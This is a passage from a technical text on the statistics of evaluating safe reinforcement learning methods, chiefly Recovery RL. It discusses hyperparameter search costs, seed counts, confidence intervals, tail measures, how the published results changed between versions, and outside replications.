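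With few runs the standard errors are large, so more settings count as "not clearly below", and the rule tends to pick cautious ones. A fixed floor on successes avoids this. For a recovery method, the rule could be to take the setting with the fewest cumulative violations among those with at least 80 percent of the unconstrained learner's successes. If no setting reaches the floor, the paper would report that and show the setting with the most successes.

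After tuning, the reported runs need fresh seeds. Suppose a method averages 40 violations per run whatever its settings, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs. The best of 20 settings, with three runs each, will appear to average about 24, purely by luck. The best of five settings, also with three runs each, will appear to average about 30. Reporting those same runs would make the method with the larger search look a fifth safer than an identical method with the smaller one. New runs of the chosen settings would average about 40 for both methods.

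Searching 20 settings with three seeds each takes 60 runs per method and task, and ten fresh runs bring the total to 70. The Recovery RL experiments compare eight agents, counting both versions of Recovery RL and the unconstrained learner, so this protocol would need 560 runs per task. In CRAX, one 500-million-step run of SAC takes 41 minutes on Reacher Reach, so the 60 search runs for one SAC-based method would take 41 hours on one processor. A recovery method would take longer because it also trains a critic and a recovery policy. This is manageable for a laboratory with a few such machines but a lot for a student with one.

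Violations are counted separately. In an invented example, a recovery method averages 40 violations per run over all the settings in its search and 25 with its best setting, while a Lagrangian method averages 100 over its search and 60 with its best setting.

| | Recovery | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 60 runs | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Reported runs, 10 runs | 250 | 600 |
| Total | 2,650 | 6,600 |

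A plot of the reported runs would leave out about nine tenths of the violations in either column. In a simulator the omitted violations do no harm, and a paper can mention them in a sentence, but on hardware they cause most of the damage. Violations from collecting the offline data count only once, since every run in the search can reuse the data.

The search isn't worthwhile for someone who wants to train a single robot. It causes 2,400 violations and prevents 15 in each later run, so it breaks even only after 160 runs. Such a user will pick plausible settings without a search, and should expect about the average over the search, 40 violations with the recovery method and 100 with the other, rather than the tuned figures. Papers can report this average without any extra training, because the search has already produced it. In this example, the average gives the recovery method a larger lead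 in absolute terms, 60 violations per run instead of 35. Thananjeyan's group was trying to demonstrate this sort of advantage with its sensitivity experiment.

Researchers can do some of the search without causing new violations. Thananjeyan et al. plotted the pretrained critic for their navigation tasks at several discounts, which requires only the offline data. A researcher could also hold back some offline episodes and check how many steps before each recorded violation the critic flags danger, and how often it does so in episodes that ended safely. Discounts that fail this check don't need to be tried on the robot. Because the critic will change once the agent starts acting, the check can rule out bad settings but can't identify the best one.

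When the search does have to happen on a real robot, giving each method the same number of runs may not be fair. An alternative is to set the same limit on total violations for each method. With a limit of 1,000, the recovery method in the example could complete 25 runs, enough for eight settings with three runs each, while the Lagrangian method could complete ten runs, enough for three settings. The safer method therefore gets a larger search. This would be a bias in a simulator, but on hardware it reflects a real advantage, because the engineers who pay for the broken grippers would face the same limit.

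## Random seeds and the uncertainty of violation counts

After tuning, a researcher trains each chosen setting several more times with new seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights of the neural networks and the positions of the obstacles. Violation totals can vary several-fold between runs that differ only in their seed. The average in a paper is therefore an estimate, and it can be a poor one when there are few runs.

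### Why violation totals vary more than returns

Researchers can reduce the noise in a run's return by averaging its last 100 episodes. This doesn't work for a cumulative violation count, which includes every violation from early in training. Two runs of one method can end with equally safe policies but have totals as far apart as 301 and 13, the number of times two robots fell while learning to walk.

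Violations also cluster in particular runs. If each of 500 episodes had an independent 8 percent chance of a violation, totals would average 40 with a standard deviation of about 6. A standard deviation of 15 around the same average, as in the invented tuning example, means some runs have a persistently higher rate than others. In a recovery method, the critic is a likely cause, since an agent whose critic underestimates one kind of danger can run into it repeatedly. Longer training doesn't average these differences away. Runs with rates of 2 and 10 percent have 10 and 50 violations after 500 episodes, and 20 and 100 after 1,000.

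The totals are also skewed, because they can't fall below zero but can rise as high as the number of episodes. Good runs therefore cluster near zero, and a failed run lands far above them. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that training performance often has two peaks, one near the starting level and one near the final level, and that the standard deviation describes such data poorly.

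### Twenty seeds in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues used their fast simulator to measure how many seeds a comparison needs. They trained eight baselines with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks and computed a 95 percent confidence interval (a range built to contain the method's true average 95 percent of the time) for each final score. The interval's half-width was about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. They saw little gain after five seeds and used ten for their main results.

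At ten seeds, the half-width was around 5 percent on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30 percent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. At 20 seeds, it was still about 30 percent on the hardest tasks, though doubling the number of runs would have cut it to about 21 percent if the spread between runs had stayed the same. The group attributes this to the agent occasionally failing to learn a useful policy.

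On Reacher Reach and Point Push, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar violation counts, and the next 17 runs did not match them. A reader cannot tell this from the three-seed interval alone.

These percentages are weak evidence about violations during training, because each one averages over all eight baselines and over both reward and cost, and describes only the final policy. Runs that exceeded the cost limit by very different amounts during training can end with similar costs, so the percentages can understate the uncertainty in training violations. Dividing by the mean can also overstate uncertainty when the mean is tiny, since a final cost of 0.4 with a half-width of 0.4 counts as 100 percent. Training totals probably need more seeds than final rewards do, but the study didn't test that.

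*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more reassuring. It reports similar rewards and safe costs on Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks whether results are averaged over three seeds or six. However, the six seeds include the original three, so the two averages are not independent. The method also learns from recorded data, which removes the randomness of early exploration that probably causes much of the variation in violations when an agent learns online.

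### One bad run in ten

In an invented example, method A has 5 violations in nine of its ten runs and 200 in the tenth, while method B has 20 in every run. The interquartile mean in the table drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

| Violations per run | Method A | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.5 | 20 |
| Interquartile mean | 5 | 20 |
| Mean of the worst two runs | 102.5 | 20 |
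| Worst run | 200 | 20 |

The rival has slightly fewer violations by the mean, but method A has a quarter as many by the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean describes a typical run, and someone about to train one expensive robot cares at least as much about the one run in ten that would wreck it.

A smaller experiment could easily miss that run. If one run in ten fails, the probability of seeing no failure is $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, with three seeds and $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, with ten. It takes 29 seeds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A three-seed experiment on method A can't produce an average near the true one, because the average is 5 violations in 73 percent of cases and 70 or more in the rest. An average of 5 would make method A look four times as safe as its rival, while the higher averages would probably never be written up.

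### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose that $n$ runs have an average total of $\bar X$ and a standard deviation of $s$. The standard error estimates how much the average would move if somebody repeated the whole experiment with new seeds, and the usual confidence interval multiplies it by a factor from Student's t-distribution:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \bar X \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

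For a 95 percent confidence interval, the factor is 4.3 with three runs and 2.3 with ten, and it approaches 2 as runs are added. It is larger for small experiments because an estimate of $s$ from a few runs is unreliable.

Papers shade their curves with a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and the bands look alike, so the caption has to say which one is shown and how many runs it comes from. A standard deviation shows how much runs differ, and it doesn't shrink as researchers add runs. A band of one standard error on either side of the mean, computed from three runs, contains the true average only 58 percent of the time, even when the violation totals are normally distributed. A result from a single run, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "an anecdote", has no band.

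For method A, the standard deviation is 61.7 and the standard error is 19.5, so the t interval runs from about −20 to 69 violations. A violation count cannot be negative, so a symmetric interval is a poor fit for these skewed counts.

The bootstrap avoids assuming a shape:

1. Take the totals of the $n$ runs.
2. Draw $n$ of them at random with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
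3. Compute the average of the draw.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the averages.

For method A this gives an interval from 5 to 63.5. The rival method's mean of 20 lies well inside it, so the two means are statistically indistinguishable.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but warns that it generally needs more data to give a tight interval. The paper prefers the t interval where the distribution of scores allows, because it is more powerful. The bootstrap also can only resample the runs that were observed, so if method A's bad run had not occurred, its bootstrap interval would have gone from 5 to 5.

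Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested the accuracy of bootstrap confidence intervals in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 Atari games, drew thousands of small sets of runs, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the 200-run average. They conclude that an accurate 95 percent interval for a single game's mean score needs at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games 30 were too few. Five to ten runs per game were enough when they resampled runs separately within each game and computed one score over all 26. A recovery paper with six tasks gains less from this pooling, and its claims are often about one task.

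Test episodes from the same training run share a policy, so an uncertainty interval for violation counts should come from resampling whole runs rather than individual episodes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* added an image model's danger signal to a Lagrangian method. On its hardest driving setting, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the limit fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent, with ten training runs per method and 50 test episodes per run. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would give an interval of about 7 to 17.5 points for the reduction. The paper correctly resamples whole runs, which gives a wider interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points.

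*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning, insists on the same point when it calculates how many seeds a claim needs. The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two constants stand for a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With a $\sigma$ of 5 percentage points, an improvement of 5 points takes 16 seeds, one of 3 points takes 44, and one of 2 points takes 99. For violation totals with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, confirming that a method halves them takes 9 runs per method, and confirming a cut of a quarter takes 36.

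Ten seeds can therefore support a claim of a large reduction in violations, but rarely a claim of a modest one. The formula also assumes fairly well-behaved totals. For method A and its rival, whose means differ by 4.5, it gives a requirement of about 1,300 runs of method A.

### The interquartile mean needs a tail measure beside it

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. Across a suite of games, the ordinary mean can depend almost entirely on a few games with enormous scores, while the median is unaffected by zero scores on nearly half of the games.

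When counting violations, the outliers that trimming removes are important evidence of how unsafe a method is. With ten runs, the trimming removes at least the two worst, so a method that fails in a fifth of its runs can get the same score as one that never fails. Pooling tasks makes this worse. With eight tasks and ten runs on each, the trimming drops the 20 highest of 80 normalised totals, and those could be every run on the two most dangerous tasks. The probability of improvement, another measure the group proposes, also ignores how severe the failures are. If method A beats its rival in nine runs out of ten, it scores 0.9 however bad the tenth run is.

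For this reason, Chan and colleagues pair a trimmed measure with a tail measure, the conditional value at risk. It averages the worst runs, and the user chooses what share of runs to include. They apply it to final performance, but it works equally well on violation totals, where the highest totals are the worst. The mean of the worst two runs in the table above is this measure with a share of one fifth. When Chan and colleagues compared common algorithms, those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

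A tail measure computed from ten runs depends on only one or two of them, so it is very noisy. In the 35 percent of experiments where method A has no bad run, it equals 5, as the other summaries do. It makes a bad run visible when one occurs but can't make up for too few runs. It is useful to also report Agarwal and colleagues' score distribution, which for violations plots the share of runs with more than $\tau$ violations against $\tau$. Method A's curve would drop to 0.1 at 5 violations and stay there until 200, which would make the bad run easy to see.

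*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents a method related to recovery learning. The method trains a backup policy that can steer the system to a small region known to be safe, then adjusts every proposed action so that the backup policy can still reach that region. Yun, Li and Azizan trained each method with ten seeds and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes. They report three safety figures: the share of safe episodes over all runs, the interquartile mean of the per-run shares, and the deepest violation. In one task a wheeled vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of a lane, and in the other a drone flies a loop under a 3-metre ceiling.

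| Task and baseline | Safe episodes, all runs | Interquartile mean of runs | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, SAC with Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.03 m |
| Lane, CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 76.94 m |
| Drone, CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 2.41 m |
| Drone, SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 100% | 0.004 m |

Trimming made CPO look 10 to 13 points better. It made the Lagrangian method look worse on the lane task, where it removed the few good runs. The last column changes the comparison again, because CPO kept the vehicle in its lane in more than twice as many episodes as the Lagrangian method, but its vehicle once left the lane by 77 metres. On the drone task, the high-penalty agent had roughly ten unsafe episodes in 10,000 and still had a perfect interquartile mean. All these figures describe trained policies. The same three columns would also work for training totals, with the worst run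 in place of the deepest violation.

### Comparing methods on the same seeds

Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equally safe. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference between the methods. They also describe a case where a gain was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more, so "no significant difference" after ten runs often means only that ten were too few.

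Pairing can sharpen a comparison. The researcher gives run 1 of both methods the same seed, does the same for run 2 and so on, and analyses the differences within pairs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between paired totals, the variance of a difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B ,$$

so pairing pays only when $\rho$ is clearly above zero. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs all its seed comparisons, with up to 24 pairs, and reports confidence intervals in all its main tables.

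Neural network training runs that share a seed may be almost uncorrelated. Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets, because graphics processors don't always perform their arithmetic in the same order. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* includes a similar check, in which four seeds appeared in two separately trained sets with the same settings. The sets' rates of very costly episodes differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement the paper reports. The improvement's interval excludes zero, but the paper treats only the direction of the effect as established.

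When comparing recovery methods, it is better to pair runs by offline dataset than by seed. Researchers can collect a new dataset for each run number and give dataset 1 to run 1 of every method that uses offline data. A dataset that happens to lack one type of accident would then harm all of those methods, and part of that effect would cancel when their violation counts are subtracted. If every run shares a single dataset, the spread between runs omits the variation between datasets, and the confidence interval is too narrow for anyone who will collect their own.

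Permutation tests suit small, skewed samples. For unpaired runs, the test shuffles the method labels and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* acknowledges this limit in its easiest driving setting. The new method did worse on all three seeds, and the bootstrap interval for the harm, 5.3 to 35.3 points, excluded zero, but the exact test could not confirm the harm. With five runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.004.

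For paired runs, the test flips the sign of each difference at random, and its result depends on the statistic. In the invented example, method A has fewer violations than its rival in nine of ten pairs, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. If the statistic is instead the sum of the differences, half of all sign patterns give a total at least as unfavourable to method A as the real one, so the p-value is 0.5. Method A is usually safer, but these runs don't show whether it is safer on average. Researchers should choose the statistic before seeing the runs.

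Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Testing a new method against six baselines on six tasks takes 36 comparisons, and if no real differences exist, about two will look significant at the 5 percent level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting the intervals for the number of comparisons, and Chan and colleagues build a correction into their tests. Agarwal and colleagues avoid significance tests because a yes-or-no result doesn't show the size of the effect.

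### When nobody has seen a violation

Zero violations in $n$ trials doesn't mean a rate of zero. If each trial independently fails with probability $p$, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a clean record a 5 percent chance satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is at most about $3/n$. A hundred clean episodes leave room for a rate of 3 percent.

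Yun and colleagues' method had no violations in 10,000 test episodes on either task, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate per episode at 0.03 percent. But those episodes came from only ten trained policies, so they are much weaker evidence about a policy from another training run. If each training run counts as one trial, the exact formula bounds the probability that a run has a violation at 26 percent after ten runs without one, and at 63 percent after three.

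The lane task's test record can't distinguish Yun and colleagues' method from the high-penalty SAC agent, because neither had a violation in 10,000 episodes. The difference is that Yun and colleagues proved their method stays safe from every starting state in the region its backup policy can handle, assuming an exact model of the vehicle. The SAC agent has no such guarantee, and the same type of agent violated the ceiling on the drone task.

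The bound is even weaker for violation totals during training. Ten clean runs limit the share of runs with any violation to 26 percent, but not the number of violations in those runs. If all 500 episodes of a run could end in a crash, the average could still be as high as 130 crashes per run. Showing that fewer than one training run in a hundred has a violation requires 299 clean runs, which is a few days' work in a fast simulator but infeasible on a single robot arm.

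## Checking the published claims for recovery methods

The main evidence for recovery methods comes from the Recovery RL experiments of Thananjeyan and colleagues. Few outside groups have repeated them, so confidence in these methods depends heavily on how reliable this one set of results is.

### The original experiments

The group tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, and on a physical surgical robot, with three.

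| Task | What the agent has to do | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 and 2 | Reach a point about 50 units away while random noise disturbs its movement | Hitting an obstacle or the edge of the workspace |
| Maze | Get from the left corridor to a point in the right one | Touching a wall or border |
| Image Maze | Cross a shorter maze using only camera images | Touching a wall |
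| Object Extraction | Grasp and lift one block among several | Toppling any block |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | Do the same while another arm sweeps back and forth | Toppling a block or touching the arm |
| Physical robot | Bring the tip of the arm within 2 mm of a target, using images from above | Touching a 3D-printed obstacle |

The simulation experiments compare Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five constrained ones: the reward penalty, the Lagrangian baseline, RCPO, RSPO and SQRL. The robot experiments compare it only with the unconstrained learner and the Lagrangian baseline. In the two block-lifting tasks, every method also received 1,000 transitions of task demonstrations to pretrain its estimate of future reward, so none had to learn to lift a block entirely by trial and error.

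The group ranked the model-free and model-based versions of Recovery RL and all the baselines by the success-to-violation ratio.

| Task | Model-free version | Model-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Both navigation tasks and both mazes | Beat every baseline | Beat every baseline |
| Object Extraction | Well behind the model-based version | Beat every baseline |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | Well behind the model-based version | Beat every baseline |
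| Physical robot | Beat both baselines | Not run |

The headline claim is that Recovery RL trades off violations and successes 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as efficiently on the robot. If two methods have the same number of successes, this multiple depends only on their violations, $V$:

$$\text{multiple} = \frac{V_{\text{baseline}} + 1}{V_{\text{recovery}} + 1}.$$

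The separate counts of successes and violations are more informative than a multiple, because a multiple of 20 can mean 19 violations compared with none or 199 compared with 9, and a multiple of 2 can mean one compared with none or 99 compared with 49. By the separate counts, no competitor was both safer and more successful than Recovery RL in any simulated task, though one had more successes with the moving obstacle.

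The block-lifting results are harder to interpret because the model-based version plans with a learned model of the environment, which no baseline has. It trains five neural networks to predict how the environment responds to actions. To choose a recovery action, it draws 400 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 40, and repeats this for five rounds. When it wins on block lifting, the cause could be the separate recovery policy or simply planning with a model. The comparison did not include a Lagrangian agent that uses the same planner to filter its actions, which would help to separate the two explanations.

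Thananjeyan's group suggests that the model-based version does better because planning compensates for errors in the safety critic. Its recovery policy also starts earlier, though. The group's tuned settings give the following warning times before a certain violation:

| Task | Model-free version | Model-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 6 steps | 8 steps |
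| Image Maze | 5 steps | 5 steps |

The model-based version had two more steps of warning than the model-free version on both block-lifting tasks, where it performed far better. On Image Maze, where both versions did well, their warning times were equal. Three tasks are too few to show that warning time caused the difference, and a longer warning may have performed worse for the model-free version in the hyperparameter search. Running both versions with the same discount and threshold would test this with little compute.

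### What changed after the first preprint

In an earlier preprint of the paper, available on one author's website, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported larger advantages of 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot.

| | First preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in simulation | 2 to 80 times | 2 to 20 times |
| Runs per method in simulation | 3 | 10 |
| Advantage on the robot | 12 times | 3 times |
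| Main robot task | Reach a target while avoiding an invisible forbidden zone | Reach a target while avoiding 3D-printed obstacles |
| How the robot's violations are detected | From the measured position of the arm | By a neural network that reads electric currents and joint positions |
| Offline transitions on the robot | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Risk threshold on Navigation 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The increase from three runs to ten does not explain why the figure of 80 disappeared, because a revision that still used three runs per method had already lowered the range to 2 to 20. That revision has the same hyperparameters as the preprint for every method in simulation, and its figures on when Recovery RL's violations happened in the simulated tasks match the preprint's to three decimal places. Recovery RL's own simulated runs were therefore almost certainly the same in both versions.

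The group gave no reason for the change. It may have rerun some baselines, perhaps after fixing a bug, or changed how it reduced the curves to a single multiple. A change of method could easily have an effect of this size. Suppose a recovery agent has 200 successes and no violations in each of three runs, for a ratio of 201, while a baseline has 200 successes in each run and 1, 40 and 40 violations. The recovery agent's advantage is 5.5 times if we average the baseline's three ratios, and 28 times if we average the baseline's counts before computing its ratio.

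The number of runs later rose from three to ten, and the range stayed at 2 to 20. This is mild evidence for the lower range, since a result that depended on a lucky set of three runs would probably have shrunk further. The ranking of methods was also stable. In both texts, the model-based version beats the baselines on every simulated task, and the model-free version lags on block lifting.

The drop from 12 to 3 on the robot has a different cause. The two figures come from different tasks, so the lower one does not correct the higher one. The group moved the task with the forbidden zone to the supplement and reported there that Recovery RL was again safer and more successful than the two baselines. The newer task tests the claim better because the arm can hit something. In the older task, entering the invisible zone damages nothing, and the arm's measured position shows every entry, apart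 from small errors caused by the cables that drive the arm.

Two other claims became more careful in the revision. In the preprint, the group found Recovery RL "less sensitive to hyperparameters" than the baselines, and in the revision it appeared "somewhat less sensitive". The group first explained the baselines' poor ratios by their tendency to sacrifice either safety or task performance. In the revision, the explanation was that the baselines in many cases completed the task about as often as Recovery RL, but with many more violations. This is more specific, and readers can check it against the counts.

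### Where the violations came from

To find out whether missed dangers or failed recoveries were more common, Thananjeyan and colleagues calculated the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active. The preprint gives these shares as averages over three runs, with standard errors:

| Task | Model-free version | Model-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
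| Navigation 2 | no violations | no violations |
| Maze | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| Object Extraction | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Image Maze | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.17 |
| Physical robot | 0.00 | not run |

In the published paper, with ten runs, the share of violations that the critic flagged beforehand is about 0.95 to 0.98 for Object Extraction. The zero for Navigation 1 means little, because the agent hardly ever violated a constraint there. In the maze and the block-lifting tasks, the critic usually flagged the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the robot and in Image Maze, the critic missed most violations, so the researchers concluded that it was the bottleneck.

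The critic failed on the tasks where the agent sees only images. A shortage of recorded violations is unlikely to be the reason. The offline data for Image Maze had the largest share of violating transitions of any task, 17 percent, while Object Extraction had less than 2 percent and its critic flagged nearly every violation. The critic seems more likely to have had trouble judging distance to a wall from pixels. Collecting more deliberate collisions might therefore help less than giving the critic a better way to process images.

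The same breakdown limits the group's proposal to have the critic call a human supervisor. This might work for block lifting, where an alarm preceded nearly every accident, if the human could react within the few steps available. On the robot, it would have prevented none of the recorded violations, because the critic raised no alarm before any of them.

A high share doesn't prove that the recovery policy is to blame because, as the group points out, a violation also counts as a recovery failure if the critic detects danger too late. In the maze, the settings allow only two steps of warning before a certain collision, and a moving agent may need more than two steps to stop. The share in the table is therefore an upper limit on the recovery policy's errors, and the remainder is a lower limit on the critic's errors.

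The threshold also affects the share. With a threshold of zero, the recovery policy would be active almost all the time, so almost every violation would look like a recovery failure, however good the critic was. Comparing shares between tasks with different thresholds is therefore risky.

The share also doesn't measure how often recovery works. In an invented example, one agent switches to recovery in 200 episodes and another in 20. Each has an accident in 10 of those episodes, plus one accident with recovery inactive. Both have a share of 0.91, but recovery succeeded 95 percent of the time for the first agent and 50 percent of the time for the second.

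Some shares also rest on very few violations. For Image Maze, the model-based version's mean and standard error are both about 0.167. With three runs, the only shares between 0 and 1 that produce these numbers are 0, 0 and 0.5. The run at 0.5 may have had just two violations, one with recovery active and one without. The result for the moving obstacle, 0.83 ± 0.17, similarly comes from two runs at 1 and one at 0.5.

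In a simulator, a researcher can test more cleanly whether the recovery policy or the critic caused a violation. The researcher could save the state at each switch to the recovery policy and restart from there with a much stronger controller, such as a planner that uses the simulator as its model. If the stronger controller avoids the violation, the recovery policy was at fault. If it can't, the critic probably triggered the switch too late. The researcher should also report how often the recovery policy took over and how many of those episodes ended safely.

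### Outside tests of Recovery RL and its relatives

Luo and Ma provide the most detailed outside test of the original algorithm. They ran the code that Thananjeyan's group released as a baseline for their own method and got the poor results described earlier on balancing tasks.

Their settings probably explain part of this. They chose a risk discount of 0.6 from four candidates and a threshold of 0.5. (Their list of candidate thresholds, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, probably contains a misprint, because it doesn't include 0.5.) With this discount, a violation that is certain to happen in two steps scores only 0.36, so it can't trigger recovery. A violation at the next step triggers recovery only if its probability is above 83 percent. The tuned settings in the original experiments give between two and eight steps of warning. On a balancing task, where a pole that has started to fall keeps falling,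 one step of warning is probably too little.

The comparison also mixes differences between recovery methods with differences between learners. Luo and Ma wrote their own version of SAC, which adjusts its randomness during training, while the Recovery RL code keeps the randomness fixed. They suspect that this adjustment is why their SAC did better than Recovery RL and SQRL. Their SAC also received a penalty for unsafe episodes, while Recovery RL did not. They chose a penalty of 30 after trying four values. With a penalty of 100, SAC had about 167 violations, slightly fewer than with 30, but its reward after a million steps could be below 2.

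Their result is evidence that Recovery RL doesn't work well on a new task after a small search, which matters to anyone who plans to download the code. It is weaker evidence against the original claim, because the critic had so little warning time and the SAC baseline had a better learner. Rerunning their four tasks with a longer warning time and the same SAC underneath both methods would help.

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) puts Recovery RL into a common codebase for autonomous driving, along with methods including Safety Layer, an off-policy Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor Critic. All of them learn from stored experience, which removes the mismatch between off-policy recovery methods and on-policy baselines that affects many benchmark comparisons. The tests use a toy environment and a simulator with realistic vehicle dynamics. The library is useful, but *SafeRL-Kit* also introduces its own method,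 Exact Penalty Optimization, and describes it as surprisingly effective and robust. This is a conflict of interest, and Luo and Ma had the same one.

The same toolkit appears in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), which covers six benchmarks ranging from basic robot control to driving. In one, a four-legged robot runs down an avenue and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. In another, a cart must keep a pole upright without letting it rotate too fast. A third is Safety Gym's Point Goal.

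These tasks test Recovery RL outside the conditions it was designed for. Exceeding a speed limit doesn't break a robot, and running along an avenue has no point at which the task succeeds, so the success-to-violation ratio has no natural meaning. Learning curves on such tasks can show whether a recovery policy lowers cost at a similar return, but they can't confirm or refute a claimed 2- to 20-fold improvement in that ratio. Recovery also differs, because a running robot can return to safety by slowing down, while a gripper next to a leaning block has to move precisely.

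*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests TU-Recovery, a closely related method. Over training, TU-Recovery had significantly fewer violations than an unconstrained learner. This supports the basic idea, but the comparison is weak because the unconstrained learner has no reason to avoid violations. The experiment had no Lagrangian or penalty baseline.

The paper then tests the trained task policies with the recovery policy switched off, which shows how much safety the task policies themselves have learned.

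| Training of the task policy | Reward | Cost | Reward-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 23.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| With the auxiliary reward "SL" | 22.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| With the auxiliary reward "GC" | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

Training with the SL reward reduced the cost by 46 percent and the reward by 6 percent. So a task policy trained with a recovery policy can learn to be safer if its own reward encourages safety. The result also suggests that a policy trained only on the task reward depends on the recovery policy, so a robot could become much less safe if the recovery policy were removed after training.

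The auxiliary rewards made less difference during training, while the recovery policy was still active. With the SL reward, one of the paper's two reward-to-cost ratios for training fell from 1.23 to 1.05, and the other rose from 2.56 to 2.68. The improvement in the table is therefore mainly in safety after training, and the evidence that the SL reward reduces violations during training is weak.

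MESA builds directly on Recovery RL and adapts a critic to a new environment. Its experiments test whether earlier experience helps the method adapt, so they don't independently check the original comparison.

Direct outside tests of Recovery RL are therefore scarce, and the setup of the most detailed one probably put the method at a disadvantage. All of this evidence comes from groups with their own methods to promote.

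### A neighbour that starts from a safe policy

SOOPER, a newer method by Wendl and colleagues, also hands control to another policy when danger approaches, but it assumes much more knowledge at the start, in the form of a conservative policy that is already safe. This prior policy may come from a simulator or from offline data, and it can be bad at the task as long as it keeps the expected cost within the limit.

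SOOPER then works as follows:

1. It trains several neural networks to predict what the environment does. Where the networks disagree, the agent knows little.
2. Before each action, it adds the cost already incurred in the episode to an estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The estimate is higher in places where the networks disagree.
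3. If the sum is below the cost limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.
4. After the episode, it updates the networks and trains the exploring policy inside the learned model. There, an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 10 so far. If the estimated future cost is 12, the sum is 22 and the agent goes ahead. If the networks disagree and this raises the estimate to 17, the sum is 27 and the prior policy takes over. (The actual method also discounts later costs.)

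Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the agent's usual mixture of task and recovery actions, whereas SOOPER's estimates the cost of switching to the fallback immediately after the proposed action. SOOPER rejects the action if even an immediate switch would incur too much cost. This directly addresses late alarms, which the breakdown of Recovery RL's violations can't separate from failures of the recovery policy.

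Step 4 serves the same purpose as relabelling in Recovery RL. The exploring policy learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to the modest reward of the prior policy, so training pushes it toward safe actions that earn more.

Wendl's group proves that, with high probability, every episode meets the constraint. The proof requires the prior policy to be safe under every model of the environment consistent with what the agent knows at the start. It also assumes that the environment changes smoothly, with known bounds on how fast. The practical version uses neural networks, so the experiments show how well the method works when these conditions hold only approximately.

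The group ran five seeds per experiment and started every method from the same prior policy. The baselines were CRPO and a primal-dual method, both standard for constrained problems, and SAILR (Wagener and colleagues, 2021), which is closer to recovery learning. SAILR hands control to a backup policy when a proposed action looks too much worse than the backup policy's own action, a rule called advantage-based intervention.

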